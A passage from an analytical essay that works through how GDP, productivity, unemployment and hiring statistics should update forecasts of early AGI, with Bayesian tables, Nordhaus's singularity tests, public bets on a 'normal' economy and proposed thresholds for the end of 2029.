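| Forecaster | Growth expected with rapid AI | Probability of rapid AI before | Probability after growth of 2.5% |
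|---|---|---|---|
| Surveyed economists | 3.8%, give or take 2 points | 14% | 8% |
| Even odds, economists' view of growth | 3.8%, give or take 2 points | 50% | 36% |
| Even odds, explosive growth | 10%, give or take 3 points | 50% | 2% |

The last two forecasters have the same views about AI, but because they disagree about economics, one ends up at 36% and the other at 2% after seeing the same statistic.

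The economists' 8% is fairly robust, since using the typical economist's own range instead of the pooled one gives 9%. The 2% depends heavily on the assumption that the forecaster is almost certain rapid AI would transform growth within the period. If she allowed a one-in-five chance that growth would look ordinary despite rapid AI, she would end at 18%. The calculation also relies on the economists' view of growth without rapid AI, assumes the official growth figure is correct, and uses the rapid scenario as a proxy for AGI, although that scenario also requires capable robots.

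### When the fast growth begins

Growth is already very unlikely to average 10% over 2025–2029. If it is 2.5% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 15% over the next three years. Someone with an insider timeline today is more likely to expect ordinary growth until AGI has been on sale for a while. Three years at 2.5% and two at 10% would average 5.5%, which is much closer to normal.

The next table repeats the calculation for someone who starts with even odds and then sees average growth of 2.5%. The assumed spread narrows as the number of fast years falls, because fewer years depend on what AI does.

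| Growth jumps to 10% at the start of | Expected average, 2025–2029 | Assumed standard deviation | Probability of rapid AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10% | 3 points | 2% |
| 2027 | 7% | 2.5 points | 10% |
| 2028 | 5.5% | 2 points | 19% |
| 2029 | 4% | 1.5 points | 36% |
| 2030 | 2.5% | Same as without rapid AI | 50% |

A company that finished AGI in late 2029 would fall in the last row, where growth figures for the decade are no evidence.

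Using the five-year average weakens the test because it includes years for which both sides predicted the same thing. Someone who expects 10% growth in 2028 and 2029 should look at those two years alone. If growth is 2.5% in both, and the standard deviation without rapid AI is 2 points, her probability falls from 50% to about 3%, compared with 19% using the five-year average.

The ordinary figures published up to November 2026 should lower confidence in insider timelines very little, because few insiders expected the national totals to move this soon. Amodei agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet. If such figures were 90% likely with AGI on the way and 95% likely without it, they would lower a 50% probability that AGI is on the way to 49%.

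### Broad replacement, research first and slow adoption

Ordinary statistics should lower confidence most in forecasts of broad labor replacement, because a rise of several percentage points in productivity growth would show in the data within a year or two. If productivity, unemployment and junior hiring all look ordinary through 2029, these forecasts are very probably wrong about timing.

Ordinary statistics should lower confidence less in forecasts that expect AI to automate AI research before other work than in other forecasts. How much less depends on when the company starts selling its AGI. Hiring of junior programmers is a better test of these research-first forecasts than GDP.

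If capable AI were adopted slowly, national statistics would look nearly the same as they would without AGI, so they can provide only weak evidence against capable AI with slow adoption.

The table below shows how someone might divide a 50% chance of early AGI among the three. The middle column gives their estimate of how likely growth and unemployment are to look ordinary through 2029 in each case.

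| View | Probability before | Chance of ordinary figures | Probability after ordinary figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad labor replacement | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| Research first | 15% | 50% | 11% |
| Capable AI, slow adoption | 15% | 85% | 19% |
| No early AGI | 50% | 90% | 68% |

Her overall probability of early AGI falls from 50% to 32%. Scenarios with slow adoption used to make up less than half of that probability and now make up more than half. She should now expect much milder economic effects from AGI in its first few years, even if she still thinks it is close.

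### The price of appealing to lags

Flat statistics can't refute someone who says in advance that AGI won't show in the statistics before 2030, but that person also can't treat a boom as confirmation. The table shows this for people who all start with even odds on early AGI and put the chance of a boom without early AGI at 5%.

| Chance of a boom by 2030 if AGI is early | Probability of early AGI after flat data | Probability of early AGI after a boom |
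|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 94% |
| 40% | 39% | 89% |
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% |

In each row, the confidence levels after the two possible results average to the original 50% when weighted by how likely each result is. So if one result would raise confidence in a forecaster's view, the other must lower it. If she put the chance of a boom at 2%, below the skeptic's 5%, a boom would count against her view.

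An honest update uses the probabilities a person held before seeing the data. Suppose someone says in 2026 that a boom is 80% likely if AGI is early. The data stay flat, and in 2030 he explains that adoption always takes a long time. Based on his 2026 probabilities, his confidence in early AGI should now be 17%. His explanation lets him stay near 49%, but only because it revises his 2026 forecast after the fact.

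In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, a blogger and coauthor of *AI 2027*, gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is clearly smarter than the best human minds in 90% of fields. He expects the weaker AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI exists before businesses have finished adopting human-level AI. Ordinary productivity and employment figures in 2029 would therefore be little evidence against his forecast, and by the same logic he should not treat strong growth in 2028 as much evidence for it.

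The claim that adoption takes time is more useful as a forecast if it includes a length of time, because without one it is compatible with any data. Amodei allowed up to five years between powerful AI and trillions of dollars in revenue, so powerful AI in 2028 followed by modest revenue in 2033 would contradict his forecast.

### What would move the generalists

Economists and superforecasters gave the rapid scenario similar odds. They also need to say what would change their minds, and the normal curves roughly indicate this for the economists.

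| Average GDP growth, 2025–2029 | Economists' probability of rapid AI |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7% |
| 2.5% | 8% |
| 3.3% | 11% |
| 3.8% | 14% (no change) |
| 5.0% | 30% |

The median economist forecasts 3.3% growth in the rapid scenario, yet growth at that rate would slightly lower economists' confidence that the scenario had happened. Their pooled range for rapid AI is so wide that it doesn't strongly predict any one figure, and 3.3% would also be unremarkable without rapid AI. Growth would have to average more than about 3.8% to raise their confidence. Above 6%, the two curves become inconsistent with each other, so the method can't be used to estimate how much explosive growth should change their confidence.

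Labor force participation gives a similar result. The pooled range for the start of 2030 is 53.1% to 64.4% in the rapid scenario and 56.9% to 65.2% with no assumption about AI. On these curves, participation of 61% would lower the probability of rapid AI from 14% to 9%, and only a rate below about 58.5% would raise it. Applying this update on top of the one from GDP as if the two were independent would be wrong, because a recession or a change in immigration affects both.

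The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for labor productivity growth of 2.0% with no assumption about AI, 2.5% in the moderate scenario and 3.2% in the rapid one. If these are five-year averages, like the GDP forecasts, productivity would have to grow almost 4% a year from 2027 to 2029 to average 3.2%, after growing a little over 2% a year in 2025 and 2026.

Generalists, like insiders who appeal to lags, can find explanations for statistics that seem to count against their forecasts. If growth reached 5% in 2028, someone who expects AGI in the 2040s could credit data-center construction, or say that AI is an unusually good ordinary technology. Either explanation might be true, but someone who thinks 5% growth would fit comfortably with late AGI can't also present 2.5% growth as strong evidence for it.

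Evidence about AI itself would probably shift AGI timelines sooner than ordinary statistics would. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering late dates if AI automates more than half of AI research or completes software projects of several weeks by itself. They also mention job displacement and productivity as signals for workforce policy, but attach no numbers to them.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

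The most careful published attempt to use ordinary statistics to test for an AI-driven acceleration predates ChatGPT. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year and asked what the data should look like before then.

His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If a delivery company's computers keep getting cheaper but every van still needs a driver, the elasticity is below one. Drivers soon make up nearly all of the company's costs, and better computers no longer do much to raise its productivity. If the elasticity is above one, computers can replace the drivers, so the company spends a growing share of its budget on the input that is improving fastest, and its productivity growth speeds up. In a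 whole economy with an elasticity above one, the extra output also pays for more computers.

In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10% a year, the elasticity is 1.25, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus checked US data for several signs suggested by the simulation.

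| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Date implied by the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labor and capital above one | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth speeding up | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rising | Positive | About 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Negative | None |
| Information technology a rising share of all capital | Positive | More than a century away |
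| TFP growing quickly outside information technology | Negative | None |

The last test addresses the objection that official figures miss the gains. If businesses were getting much better technology than statisticians recorded, the industries using it should show unexplained growth. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this up to 2014. He also warned that faster productivity growth alone would be a poor indicator, since it can have other causes.

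The date of 2100 comes from his simulation, in which growth passes 20% at about the time capital's share of income reaches 80%. In his data, that share was rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. Starting from the current share gives almost the same date. Labor received 53.0% of US business output in the third quarter of 2026, which leaves 47% for everything else. At 0.47 points a year, that remaining share would reach 80% in about 70 years.

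This is good evidence that no singularity was under way, but weak evidence about whether one could start soon. A straight line is a poor way to project a process that is supposed to accelerate. More importantly, the elasticity reflects what past technology could replace. AGI would be able to do work that only people have been able to do, so its arrival could raise the elasticity abruptly, and earlier data would not reveal this in advance.

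The tests also overlap. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant reduced the six tests to two kinds of evidence. He accepted both as evidence against a singularity soon. He thought that economic arguments of this sort, taken alone, would put his probability of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, though he would still give an early date a meaningful probability.

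### Public bets and open questions

In February 2026 the writer and AI skeptic Fredrik deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the US economy would still be "normal" on February 14, 2029. He listed 17 conditions, all of which must hold for him to win. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* reproduces them. The table shows how much change some of them allow.

| Condition for a deBoer win | What could happen without breaking it |
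|---|---|
| Productivity grows no more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | Growth of 6% a year, almost three times the long-run average |
| GDP between 30% lower and 35% higher than in February 2026 | Growth of 10% a year |
| Unemployment no higher than 18% | A rate above the April 2020 peak of nearly 15% |
| Participation of people aged 25–54 at least 68% | A fall of about 15 percentage points from 2025 |
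| No BLS occupational category loses half its jobs | Large losses in many occupations, as long as none halves |

According to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer chose economic statistics because people can't argue about them as they do about the meaning of AGI. In a comment there, deBoer defended the bet's wide limits by pointing out that unemployment reached 15% only a few years ago for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was hard to set thresholds another such disaster wouldn't break. That is a real difficulty, but the wide limits make the bet a poor test, because he could still win if productivity grew by 6% a year, which would be the most dramatic peacetime economic change in modern US history.

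The condition on occupations has the opposite fault, because BLS tracks some very small occupations, and one of them could halve while the rest of the economy barely changed. *zeshen's Shortform* sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. In early 2026, traders on Manifold, who bet with play money, gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all 17 conditions and, in a separate market, only a 71% chance of meeting the occupational condition alone. So most of their doubt about whether the economy would stay normal was about this one badly worded condition.

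Kling, an economist, put deBoer's chances at about 60% but expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six to eight years, so a win for deBoer in 2029 would hardly change Kling's view. Alexander apparently wanted a longer period too, replying with a ten-year timeframe according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). However, this automated summary is unreliable and also misdescribes Amodei's forecast as covering half of all jobs.

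*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate* (Grilo, 2025) describes a smaller bet with a clearer threshold. Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause of Manheim's choice if US unemployment averages more than 8% in 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause of Grilo's choice. At those stakes, Manheim's side is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of unemployment averaging above 8% is more than one in three. Manheim now looks likely to lose. If unemployment were 4.2% at the end of 2026 and rose steadily, it would have to pass 11% by December 2027 for the year's average to exceed 8%. The bet doesn't mention AI, so Manheim could also win because of an ordinary financial crisis.

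Forecasting sites have questions about less extreme outcomes. The median forecasts on Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* are that total US employment will be up 1% in 2027, down 0.5% in 2030 and down 4% in 2035. On this view, AI's main effect on employment would come after 2030.

Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* asks about AI doing whole jobs from start to finish in 2030. The estimate was 9.75%, or roughly 16 million workers. Both forecasts could be right if nearly all of those people found other work, but only 15 forecasters had answered the second question. Related questions cover outcomes too extreme to be very informative. On one, forecasters gave a 0.2% chance that the share of American adults who work would fall from about 60% now to below 50% by 2027.

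The most useful forecasting questions are conditional. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* says the site also includes questions about what employment would be with no further AI progress, or with strong GDP growth. A likelihood ratio requires one forecast for a world without AI progress and another for a world with rapid progress, so a single median forecast isn't enough.

### Thresholds for the end of 2029

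The thresholds below are rough judgments based on the forecasts, the detection times and the arithmetic of growth. Results between the values in the two middle columns would be weak evidence either way.

| Statistic | Favors rapid economic effects from AI | Counts against broad labor replacement | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity growth, 2027–2029 average | Above 4% | Below 3% | Later revisions |
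| GDP growth, 2027–2029 | Above 5% in at least one year | Below 3.5% in every year | Rebound from a recession, or a change in immigration |
| Labor force participation, start of 2030 | Below 58.5% | Above 60.5% | Retirement and lower immigration |
| Unemployment, yearly average | Above 8% without a recession | Below 5.5% in every year | A recession that officials haven't yet recognized |
| Employment of 22–25-year-olds in AI-exposed jobs, since November 2022 | Down more than 35% | Down less than 25% | A general hiring freeze |

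Annual productivity growth of 4% would be almost two points above the long-run average, enough to stand out from the usual noise over three years. The limits for young workers come from the Stanford payroll data. Their employment in jobs exposed to AI would fall about 21% by the end of 2029 if the present decline continued, and more than 35% if the pace of decline doubled every year. A hiring freeze could also cause a large fall, so the fall is more convincing evidence of AI's effect if experienced workers in the same occupations and young workers in other occupations are doing well.

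Lower immigration slows the growth of the labor force and GDP, which could hide part of a gain from AI. It also lowers the participation rate, because immigrants tend to be of working age and the remaining population is older, and this decline could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Output per hour is less sensitive to both problems. Using the participation rate for people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of retirement.

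Recessions are the most serious source of false alarms, and the best protection is to look at several statistics together. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession before 2030 with or without AGI, and half of recessions push unemployment above 8%. Suppose also that early AGI would have a separate 20% chance of doing so, and that without early AGI, other causes would have a 1% chance. Unemployment above 8% would then be about 32% likely with early AGI and 16% likely without it, so seeing it would raise a 50% probability of early AGI only to 67%. Unemployment above 8% *without* a recession would be 14% likely with early AGI and 0.7% likely without it, so seeing that would raise the same 50% to 95%. Amodei's combination of high unemployment and fast growth is therefore far better evidence than either one alone.

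The five rows provide fewer than five separate confirmations, because output enters both GDP and productivity, and a weak job market affects the other three. If each ordinary result is half as likely with early AGI as without it, treating all five as independent would lower the probability of early AGI from 50% to 3%. If they amounted to only two independent pieces of evidence, it should fall only to 20%.

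A bet on these thresholds should use the figures available in late 2030, after the annual GDP revision that September. The first figures for the end of 2029 will appear in early 2030, but recent revisions to productivity growth have been as large as the gap between the two middle columns.
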